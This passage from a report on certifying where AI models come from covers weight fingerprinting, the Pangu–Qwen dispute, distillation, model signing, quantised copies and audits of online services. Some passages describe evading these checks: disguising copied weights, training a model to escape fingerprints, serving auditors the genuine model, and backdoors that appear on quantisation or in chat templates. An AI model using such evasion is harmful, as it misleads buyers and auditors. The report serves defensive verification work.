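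Someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle the table's columns, flip the signs of some of them, or rescale and rotate the matrices, then adjust the rest of the model to match. This is like reordering the columns of a spreadsheet and updating the formulas. The model behaves as before, but comparing the two files number by number no longer works. AWM therefore undoes the disguise before it compares anything:

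1. It finds the tokens that both vocabularies contain and takes their rows from each embedding table.
2. It measures how similar every column of one table is to every column of the other, ignoring signs.
3. It pairs the columns one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This recovers the shuffling, and the signs of the matched columns reveal which ones somebody flipped.
4. It applies the same reordering and sign changes to the Q and K matrices of the first model.
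5. It compares each matrix with its counterpart in the second model and averages the results over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first works out which layers correspond.

The comparison in the last step uses a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For two matrices *X* and *Y* with the same number of rows, after subtracting each column's average, the basic version is

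CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA checks whether the same rows resemble each other in both matrices. Rotating a map changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns, and in the same way rotating or rescaling a matrix leaves its CKA unchanged. Zeng and colleagues use a version with a correction that keeps unrelated matrices from looking alike by accident.

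They tried the test on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six ways of modifying a model, and on 90 unrelated pairs. It separated the two groups perfectly, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a graphics card made for gamers. For some of the hardest cases they report only how many standard deviations the score lies from the average unrelated pair, but one can work back to an approximate similarity:

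| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version | 99.95% |
| Llama 2 7B and a Korean version | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version, after 5.5 trillion more tokens | about 38% |
| A Llama model with 8 billion parameters and one cut down from it to 1 billion | about 4% |
| The most similar of the 90 unrelated pairs | 1.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects the score, so the test would easily detect that a company had fine-tuned a public model for a few days and claimed it as its own. The result for the 1-billion-parameter Llama is much less clear. The test raised no false alarms in ninety pairs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%, and all the pairs come from just 20 models. The wide gap between most related and unrelated scores is more reassuring than the absence of false alarms.

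Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use a different property of the weights. A matrix stretches whatever it multiplies, more in some directions than in others, and its *singular values* are the amounts of stretch. Fine-tuning mostly changes the small ones. Their method, GhostSpec, multiplies pairs of matrices in each layer and compares the largest singular values of the products. The multiplication cancels out common ways of disguising a copied model. On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false alarms. They chose the threshold that gave the best score on those same pairs, so a certifier should expect slightly worse results on new ones. They also tried to train a small Llama model to escape detection and found it hard to change the singular values much without making the model worse.

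For an accusation that might end up in court, a certifier would want to know how likely a match is to arise by chance. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate this from the embedding tables. They find the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. For unrelated models it should be a random rotation, while for relatives it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reshuffling of the columns. If the tables have *n* columns and the closeness of the match is *c*, which can be at most *n*, the probability of such a match by chance is roughly

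*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! allows for every possible reshuffling. In one experiment, the 896-column embedding table of a small Qwen model was discarded and the model was retrained with a different vocabulary. After 12 billion tokens, *c* was 326, for which the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10^20,800.

Such a number rules out coincidence, but it can't show which model came first or whether the copying was allowed. It can also link two models when neither was copied from the other. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started from the same random numbers, and their test detects this even when the training data was different. In principle, two developers who independently used the same design, software and random seed could produce models that appear related. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that most fingerprint tests have concentrated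 on fine-tuned models, where detection is comparatively easy, and that this may create "a false sense of safety".

### The dispute over Pangu

In mid-2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained itself on 13 trillion tokens. Shortly afterwards a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*.

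Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's four attention matrices, Q, K, V and O. This measures how widely the numbers spread. Plotting the results from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model, and they measure how well two models' curves correlate. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had *upcycled* Qwen, which means copying a model's weights into a larger design with many specialised parts and then training that further.

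Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this. It said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

Later tests of the method have produced different results. Zeng and colleagues tried it on their 150 pairs, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. It caught 75% of the related pairs, including all ten fine-tuned models and eight of the ten upcycled ones, but only three of the ten that had gone through long further pretraining. Related pairs scored on average 1.4 standard deviations from the typical unrelated pair, compared with about 300 for AWM. Zhang and Goldstein found that the method caught 99.2% of related pairs on a different benchmark, at the same rate of false alarms. But that benchmark has no pruned models, which have had parts removed and are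 among the hardest cases.

Wang and colleagues ran GhostSpec on Pangu and found a similarity of 0.93 between it and Qwen2.5-14B, higher than the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14B and its coding version. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Their caution seems right, since the same table shows a similarity of 0.78 between Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

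Two methods therefore point to Qwen, but they are not fully independent because both summarise the same attention matrices. A summary is also weaker evidence than a match between the weights themselves. Huawei could help to settle the question by showing a neutral party an early checkpoint or the random seed used to generate its starting weights. Committing to the seed before training, as Choi and colleagues propose, would make such disputes easier to settle.

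### When only the answers are available

A certifier may have to test a suspected descendant whose developer won't hand over the weights. The certifier can then only send the model questions and study its answers.

An unusual skill can sometimes show that one model was copied from another. According to Zhang and Goldstein, investigators exposed Llama3-V in 2024 as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM by asking both about rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which carry some of the oldest known Chinese writing. There would be no reason to expect the same readings from a model whose makers had never worked on such inscriptions.

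A developer can also plant a test in a model in advance. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. They use a hash to tie the questions to the answers, so that nobody can later pick out a few odd replies and claim to have planted them. They report that these fingerprints survive fine-tuning and deliberate attempts at removal. Moonshot could have planted some in Kimi K2.5 and then asked Composer 2 the questions, without access to Cursor's traffic. A certifier could require every base model it certifies to contain such a fingerprint, and hold the secret questions itself.

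Results are much less dependable without a planted fingerprint. *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs* (2026) proposes using mathematical patterns specific to each model's outputs, but other output tests have been badly wrong. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one test gave the unrelated models Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B a perfect similarity of 1, and another gave Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B 0.997. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research showing that models with different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. Similar outputs from two chatbots therefore justify asking for their weights, but are weak grounds for withdrawing a certificate.

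### Models with several parents

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, for example by averaging them, without further training. Hobbyists like it because it needs no data and little computing power. A merged model has several parent models, which may come from different countries and carry different licences.

Suppose someone averages two models descended from Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned on licensed medical textbooks and the other on pirated ones. GhostSpec would probably link the result to Mistral-7B, since it gave similar merges scores of about 0.98. But it would also find a strong resemblance to every other close relative of Mistral-7B, including hundreds that had nothing to do with the merge. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, which can establish that three models are related but not which of the other two a given model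 is closer to.

Averaging the same parent models with the same software and settings gives the same result every time. If a developer names the parents and the recipe, the certifier can repeat the merge and compare hashes, though it still has to trace each parent.

Naming one country of origin is also a problem for many merged models and for Composer 2, which has a single parent but combines Chinese pretraining with further training by an American company. A mark could instead list each ancestor with its developer, version and certificate. The version matters because terms can change between releases. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3 under a new licence in July 2026.

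### Distillation

A distilled model, or *student*, learns from its *teacher*'s answers and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection.

An experiment by Zhang and Goldstein shows why. They trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models that shared a seed matched clearly, even when they had learned from different text, while models that shared only a dataset showed no significant match. Weight tests detect a common starting point, and a student model's developer chooses its starting point.

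A weight test can mislead a certifier about where a distilled model came from. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on answers from its much larger R1 model. A weight test on one of the Qwen models identifies the original Qwen model but misses R1, whose answers were used to train it. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a distilled Qwen model as a relative of Qwen2.5-7B, along with compressed and pruned versions. This is correct for the weights, but a buyer who wanted to know whose data shaped the distilled model would also need to know about R1 and everything R1 was trained on.

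Other evidence of distillation exists, though none of it goes very far:

- The developer's training record may list the teacher's answers as a dataset. This is the best evidence if the record is complete, and a developer that used a teacher against its terms of service has a strong reason to leave it out.
- The company that runs the teacher can see which accounts bought millions of answers. It can't see what the customer did with them, and a customer can spread its requests over many accounts.
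- The teacher's owner could plant canaries, like those that publishers can hide in their archives, in the answers it gives a suspicious account, then test the student for them.
- A student may copy its teacher's habits, and might even introduce itself by the teacher's name. But people have pasted so many chatbot answers onto the web that a model can pick these up without anyone distilling anything.

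All of these can support an accusation, but none can show that a model had no teacher. Nearly every new model has been trained on some text generated by other models, so a rule against uncertified teachers would also have to be limited to answers that a developer deliberately generated or bought, not text from stray web pages. It should exempt self-teaching too. For example, Cursor gave Composer 2 extra layers to make it run faster and trained them to imitate the predictions of the model's main part, which adds no new ancestor.

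### Three rules of inheritance

A standard-setter could require certification of every ancestor. Composer 2 would need a certified Kimi K2.5, which would need certified ancestors and teachers, much as Fairly Trained already requires certification of any third-party model that a developer builds on. Cursor could not earn the mark unless Moonshot opened its records to a certifier, however carefully Cursor chose its own data. Developers of popular base models could therefore block certification of every model built on theirs. But this is the only rule that supports a promise about all the data behind a model, and it makes recalls possible. If a certifier found stolen patient records in Kimi's training data, it would withdraw the certificates of Kimi and all its descendants.

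A minimum share would be more forgiving. A model could carry the mark if, say, certified training made up at least half of it. If Cursor's own training met the standard, Composer 2 would pass comfortably by Robinson's figure, with 75% of the compute. But a standard-setter could measure Cursor's contribution in other ways. Cursor published scores for both models on three tests of programming ability, and one can ask how much of Composer 2's score the extra training added:

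| Measure | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Cursor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 part | 4 parts | 75% |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 23% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 12% |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, as expected, since that is the company's own test. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which reduces Cursor's share to 1%. Test scores can't be divided neatly into contributions, but they show how little the share of compute reveals about where a model's abilities came from. A developer could also raise its share of compute by wasting it. It is also unclear what Robinson counted, since much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate trial answers rather than to change the weights.

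An ancestor's share of the compute also shrinks as training continues. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%. If a scheme used Fairtrade's 20% figure as the minimum share for an ancestor, Kimi would count as an ancestor of Composer 2, at 25%, but not of Composer 2.5, at 15%, even though Moonshot's training data would have shaped both.

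EU law uses a share of compute for a different purpose. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold, so it would count as a provider even if the figure were several times too high. The Commission described the threshold as indicative. It is a sensible way to decide who owes the regulator documents, but it doesn't show when a model stops being a descendant.

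The mildest rule would require only disclosure. Any developer could use the mark if it named every base model and every deliberate teacher, with versions, and stated which of them had certificates. Composer 2 would have failed at launch but could have passed a week later, when Cursor published its technical report. Cursor could have complied at launch by adding one sentence to a blog post. With that disclosure, a hospital with a policy against certain suppliers could have applied the policy immediately, but a hospital that wanted a model trained without pirated books would have learned only which developers to ask about their data.

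Disclosure works best as the minimum for every marked model, and a stronger claim about data should be reserved for models whose ancestors all have certificates. A company in Cursor's position could then get credit for its own training run if the mark stated plainly that the base model was uncertified. The certifier would also have to look for ancestors that the developer left out. If each comparison took 30 seconds, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests on smaller models, the certifier could check a new model against a thousand published ones in about eight hours. It could not check against closed models unless their developers also gave it access to the weights.

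## Checking that the served system is the certified model

Even if a certifier establishes exactly who trained Larch-70B and on what data, a hospital that pays for Larch-70B could still get its answers from a different model. Someone may have altered or compressed the file before it reached the hospital. If the hospital uses an online service, the provider may have switched to a cheaper model. Which checks the hospital can run depends mainly on whether it has the weights.

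### When the deployer has the file

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. The publisher lists every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), with a hash for each. It then signs the whole list and stores the signature in a separate file. A hospital would check a download in four steps:

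1. Download the model and its signature file.
2. Run OpenSSF's free verification program, giving it the identity of the expected signer.
3. Compare the hashes in the signed list with those on the certificate.
4. Load the model only if both checks pass.

The signer's identity matters because anyone can sign a file. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the signing work, says that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models, and that security researchers uploaded some of them to show that a familiar name doesn't prove where a model came from. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of the company's Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address.

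The company that signs a model is not always the one that developed it. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of its examples is a page for Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's signature shows that the file came from NVIDIA, so a buyer needs the certificate to connect the file with Meta's training run.

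Signing is spreading slowly. Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models as people upload them, but IBM still calls its signatures experimental. As of July 2026, Maruseac was describing automatic refusal by PyTorch and similar software as a future step, so the hospital's engineers would have to program their own start-up software to refuse a model that fails the check. They should run the check every time the model loads, because someone could alter the file after the download.

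### Quantised copies

Many deployers never load the file that the developer signed. They load a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Larch-70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 40 at 4 bits, so the hospital could run it on much cheaper hardware. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the quantisation program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a whole number times the scale. If the scale is 0.1, both 0.27 and 0.33 become 3 × 0.1.

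The result is a new file with a new hash, which the developer's signature does not cover. A third party usually makes this file and can sign it, but that signature wouldn't show that the file came from the developer's weights.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could check such files by repeating the quantisation. They studied the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild the file exactly. All 198 left out the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor. GGUF has no field for this, so the result was partly inevitable. But none of the repositories' descriptions named the compiler or processor either, and only 19 named the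 version of llama.cpp.

Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they reproduced one. Two details were missing for most of the others:

- *The recipe*: publishers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, and the label "Q4_K_M" on the page doesn't show which. Liu and Tsai read this from the published files.
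- *The rounding*: as in training, the result depends on when the processor rounds, and here a compiler setting decides that.

With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Apple one. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine that compiles it, and they never found the right settings.

Liu and Tsai had less success with the calibration file, a record of the model's results on sample text that a publisher can use to decide which weights need the most care. When they recreated the file from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. When they used their own calibration file for one model, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights came out different. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file.

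Accepting a close match would also be risky here. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary differences between computers could hide about two million small, random changes. Liu and Tsai also altered the numbers for a single word, keeping each change too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

The proposed remedy has three parts. First, llama.cpp should adopt a compiler setting that gave identical results on two machines for every file type in the main comparison. The setting raised a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance, but the project had not adopted it as of September 2026. Second, whoever quantises a model should sign a list that includes the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the software settings. Third, independent rebuilders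 should repeat the work and post matches and mismatches in an append-only log, so that users don't have to rebuild anything themselves.

This check would catch a dishonest quantiser but not a dishonest developer, because other researchers have built models that behave normally until someone quantises them, and an honest rebuild of such a model would match perfectly. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, not the formats that people produce on graphics chips.

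For a mark about origins, quantisation is a fairly minor change, because it adds no training data apart from the calibration text. A standard-setter could let a quantised copy keep the original model's claim about origins once independent rebuilders had reproduced the copy. The original's test results should not carry over, because the copy may behave differently. A hospital can avoid most of the problem by downloading signed weights and quantising them itself.

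### When the deployer sees only answers

A deployer that uses a model over the internet has no model file to hash. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 online services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion, so a customer who didn't read the list would have kept getting answers from a model they hadn't requested.

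Some changes to a served system are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

A provider might also save money by using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower precision, skipping some layers, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists these and several other substitutions, and notes that customers can't detect them from the text alone if they are rare.

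The worst cases come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) from three such services. Eleven failed a test meant to identify the model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a pass doesn't show which model will answer later requests. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but researchers had used these services in at least 187 papers.

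### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the weights are public, an auditor can run its own copy of the model and use it to judge the service's answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary questions and feeds the replies to its own copy, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For each reply, the auditor calculates

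*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

where the sums run over the tokens in the reply. Here *s* is how surprising a token was (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprise the copy would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise. A reply from the right model should have a *z* close to zero, while a reply from another model tends to contain words that the copy finds unlikely.

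Honest providers also use different settings, most importantly the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores average about zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a set limit, which was between five and eight in the main tests.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them and under 1% for most. To measure detection, they mixed in real replies from other models. With 10% of the replies substituted, the test raised an alarm this often:

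| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

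The test costs under $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip. It is good at detecting an unrelated model but unreliable at detecting the previous release, which a provider might well have left running. It also accepts some low-precision versions, so it can't be used to enforce a certificate that specifies 16-bit weights. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are wrong, because the test also raised one in 79% to 99% of audits of a service that openly adds its own instructions to every request.

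False alarms become likely if a hospital tests often. At the worst rate of 6.9%, twelve monthly tests would give a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Acting only after two alarms in a row would help, because the chance that both tests in a given pair give false alarms is about 0.5%.

Chauvin and colleagues have a different test that needs no copy of the weights. They search for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely. With the temperature at zero, the service sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make it favour one of them. If each word normally comes up half the time, three requests will give the same word by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that every prompt gives the same word three times is about 1 in 1,000.

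In laboratory tests that sent each of five prompts three times, a changed model looked more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. At the monitored services' prices, hourly testing would cost about 52 cents a year per service. A search of 131 services found usable prompts for 78% of them. The test shows only that something has changed since the first measurement, so the certifier would have to take that measurement when it knew the certified model was running.

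A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's questions and send them to the certified model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this kind of evasion and finds that statistical tests on the answers catch some forms of cheating but not others. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, tests that use them are more reliable. An auditor should at least use an ordinary customer account and ordinary-looking questions.

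### Hardware that attests to the weights

A provider can give stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that signs a hash of the software it loads. But the hash normally covers only what is loaded when the machine starts, so it leaves out the model's weights, which are loaded later.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models on such hardware, describes a way around this. It divides the model's files into blocks of four kilobytes and computes the root of a Merkle tree over them. The root becomes part of the start-up settings, which the hardware does measure. Whenever the machine reads a block of weights, the operating system checks it against the root and rejects it if it doesn't match. Anyone can download the same public model, compute the root and compare it with the one in the attestation. By Tinfoil's measurements, loading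 takes about 80% longer, but the model then runs at full speed.

The same method works for secret weights. Customers couldn't identify the model from its root, but they could tell if the model changed. A certifier could link the root to the certified model by examining the weights in confidence and putting their root on the certificate. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), protected hardware carries out the audit as well, so the developer never has to hand over the weights.

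Several companies sell attested serving, but not all of them cover the weights:

- Tinfoil does, and Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* says it publishes the expected hashes in an append-only log.
- Edgeless Systems' *Confidential AI* says that customers can verify the exact model before sending any data. The company's service is called Privatemode.
- Cohere, which develops its own models, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists the firmware, operating system, serving software and chips among the things the hardware measures, but doesn't mention the weights by name.
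- Phala's *Confidential AI Models* offers an attestation report and a signed receipt for each answer. A receipt shows who vouched for an answer, not which weights produced it, as *AEX* (2026), a proposal for such receipts, makes clear.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for a service of this kind, not a product.

These companies mostly advertise privacy, so buyers should check what the attestation covers. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) checked Venice's attested service, which runs partly on Phala's machines. The attestation covered neither the weights nor the serving software. Venice's gateway also recorded whether the next machine had passed its check, but didn't block the request if the machine had failed. Bednar, who writes software for connecting to Venice, still considers the attestation much better evidence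 than a promise.

Song's prototype needs no special hardware, but it is not yet practical for a hospital's chatbot. The provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and settings, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a random sample of the calculations behind an answer followed them. The proof took 450 seconds on a graphics card for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. By default, it also tolerates errors in just under half the work. Song argues this is acceptable because common forms of cheating affect more than that.

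### Prompts, documents, filters and tools

A system with the right weights can still behave differently because of changes made outside them. Most services add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users don't see. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which changes to the system prompt caused trouble for Grok, the chatbot on X. Liu and Tsai cite demonstrations of backdoors in the *chat template*, the file that formats a conversation before the model processes it.

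Signatures and hashes also work for these parts. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signing folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents in the format used to sign models, and OpenSSF plans to do the same. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish a cryptographic commitment to it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware signs a hash of the prompt it used, and an outsider checks that hash against the commitment without reading the prompt.

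The documents a system looks up are harder to certify because they can change often. A hospital's assistant might use treatment guidelines that doctors revise every week, and a certificate that lapsed with every revision would be useless. The certifier could instead record where the documents come from and who may change them.

Many filters and search tools contain their own models, so a certificate for Larch-70B may cover only part of the system. As with Fairly Trained's badge for single models, the seller should have to say which part it covers.

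A certificate for the whole system could treat changes like this:

| Part | What the certificate should list | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of each model, including filters and search | Hash, developer, signer and precision | The certificate ends for that model |
| Quantised copy | Its own hash, the original's hash, recipe, calibration file and software settings | The claim about origins continues if independent rebuilders get the same file, but test results lapse |
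| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes | The certificate is suspended until the certifier has checked the new files |
| System prompt and settings such as temperature | Hash or commitment, with a date | The claim about origins continues, but test results lapse |
| Retrieved documents | Sources, and who may edit them | Routine edits have no effect, but a new source requires notice |
| Tools | Names, versions and any models they use | Adding an unlisted model ends any claim about the whole system |

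The check is stricter about weights than about prompts because the mark concerns where a model came from. A new system prompt can make a model rude or unsafe, but it doesn't change the data the model was trained on. A mark that also certified good behaviour would have to lapse much more often.

### A procedure for buyers

A hospital's purchasing team could take these steps:

1. Ask the seller for the hash of every model in the system, and for the name of the company that runs each one. The team can do this today, but there is no certificate yet to compare the answers with.
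2. Write the exact version and precision into the contract, along with a duty to give notice of changes and a right to test. This is possible today if the seller agrees.
3. If the seller supplies the weights, verify the signature, make any quantised copy in-house, and check the files each time the model loads. This is possible today for models from publishers that sign, such as NVIDIA and IBM.
4. If the seller runs the model, choose a service whose attestation covers the weights, and have the hospital's software refuse to connect if the hash is wrong. This is possible today for some open models.
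5. If there is no such attestation, find a few prompts with nearly tied answers on the first day and repeat them daily. This is possible today for most services.
6. If the weights are public, also send 200 ordinary questions a month and score the replies against a reference copy. This is possible today, but for a closed model the developer would have to give the certifier access to the weights.
7. After two alarms in a row, ask the seller for an explanation and stop relying on the certificate until the seller has given a satisfactory one. The team should also report the alarms to the certifier, once there is one.

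## Keeping the certifier and the certified honest

No certifier exists yet to receive the hospital's alarms. Whoever sets one up will have to decide how to examine developers, handle false claims, and give buyers reason to trust the certifier. FLOCERT has dealt with the same problems in coffee and cocoa for more than twenty years.

### How FLOCERT grants and withdraws a certificate

A company that wants to join Fairtrade fills in a questionnaire, signs a contract and pays an application fee, which it doesn't get back if it fails. According to *Fairtrade Assurance* (2025), the manual of the certifier FLOCERT, a trader that has taken an online course and paid its first certification fee can usually start selling under a nine-month permission, so the auditor has some transactions to examine at the first audit. Farmers' organisations must be audited before they can sell.

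The auditor inspects the premises, compares contracts with invoices, and interviews workers without their managers present. At a closing meeting, the auditor lists every breach of the standard, and the company proposes a corrective measure for each. The auditor may explain a requirement but may not advise the company on how to meet it. An evaluator then reviews the findings and asks for evidence that the company has fixed the problems. A third person with no previous part in the case makes the decision. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about seven months for a trader and more than nine for a farmers' organisation.

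Certificates are valid for six years for traders and four for farmers' organisations, with further audits in between. Some of these audits are unannounced, and a company that refuses entry faces immediate suspension. In others, the auditor works from a desk and examines every transaction the trader has reported on Fairtrace. Software also screens new entries daily for inconsistencies.

FLOCERT can fine companies €500 to €5,000 for offences such as selling uncertified goods as Fairtrade. It suspends a company for serious breaches or for failing to send evidence on time, and decertifies one that still doesn't correct the problem. It can decertify a company immediately if the breach is severe enough, or if the same breach would lead to a second suspension. A company that fails repeatedly may have to wait before reapplying.

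Most of this would work for AI, but the fines would be too small. Cursor, for example, was earning more than €5,000 every two minutes in early 2026. Only losing the mark would matter to a large developer, and only if its customers cared about the mark.

### Who checks the checker

Anyone can start a certification company, so buyers need a way to tell a careful certifier from a careless one. *Accreditation* is an independent body's confirmation that a certifier is competent to do a particular job. For certifiers of products, the usual rulebook is ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012). It sets requirements for impartiality, financing and confidentiality, treats evaluation, review and decision as separate steps, and covers surveillance after certification. FLOCERT bases its procedures on it.

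SGS (2024), a large certification company, explains that a certifier seeking accreditation applies to an accreditation body, submits its procedures and audits itself, and that assessors then visit its offices. ANAB, an American accreditation body, stresses that certifiers must continually look for risks to their impartiality. For example, a certifier that was independent when it applied may later take on a client that provides half its income.

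Accreditation covers only the work the certifier applied to do. *ISO/IEC 17065*, a guide from the accreditation body IOAS, requires applicants to supply the standard they will certify against, and the accreditation certificate states this scope. An AI certifier therefore can't get accredited for tracing models until someone writes a standard for it. Until then, a company accredited to certify toys or organic food could truthfully call itself an accredited certifier while selling certificates for AI, so buyers have to check what its accreditation covers.

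Accreditors can confirm that a certifier has sensible procedures, but an auditor can follow every procedure on paper and still write a false report. Whether auditors do so depends a good deal on who chooses and pays them.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

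Factories told researchers that they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors evidently never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to a new system with four parts:

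- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

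The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of these factories so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the real pollution.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

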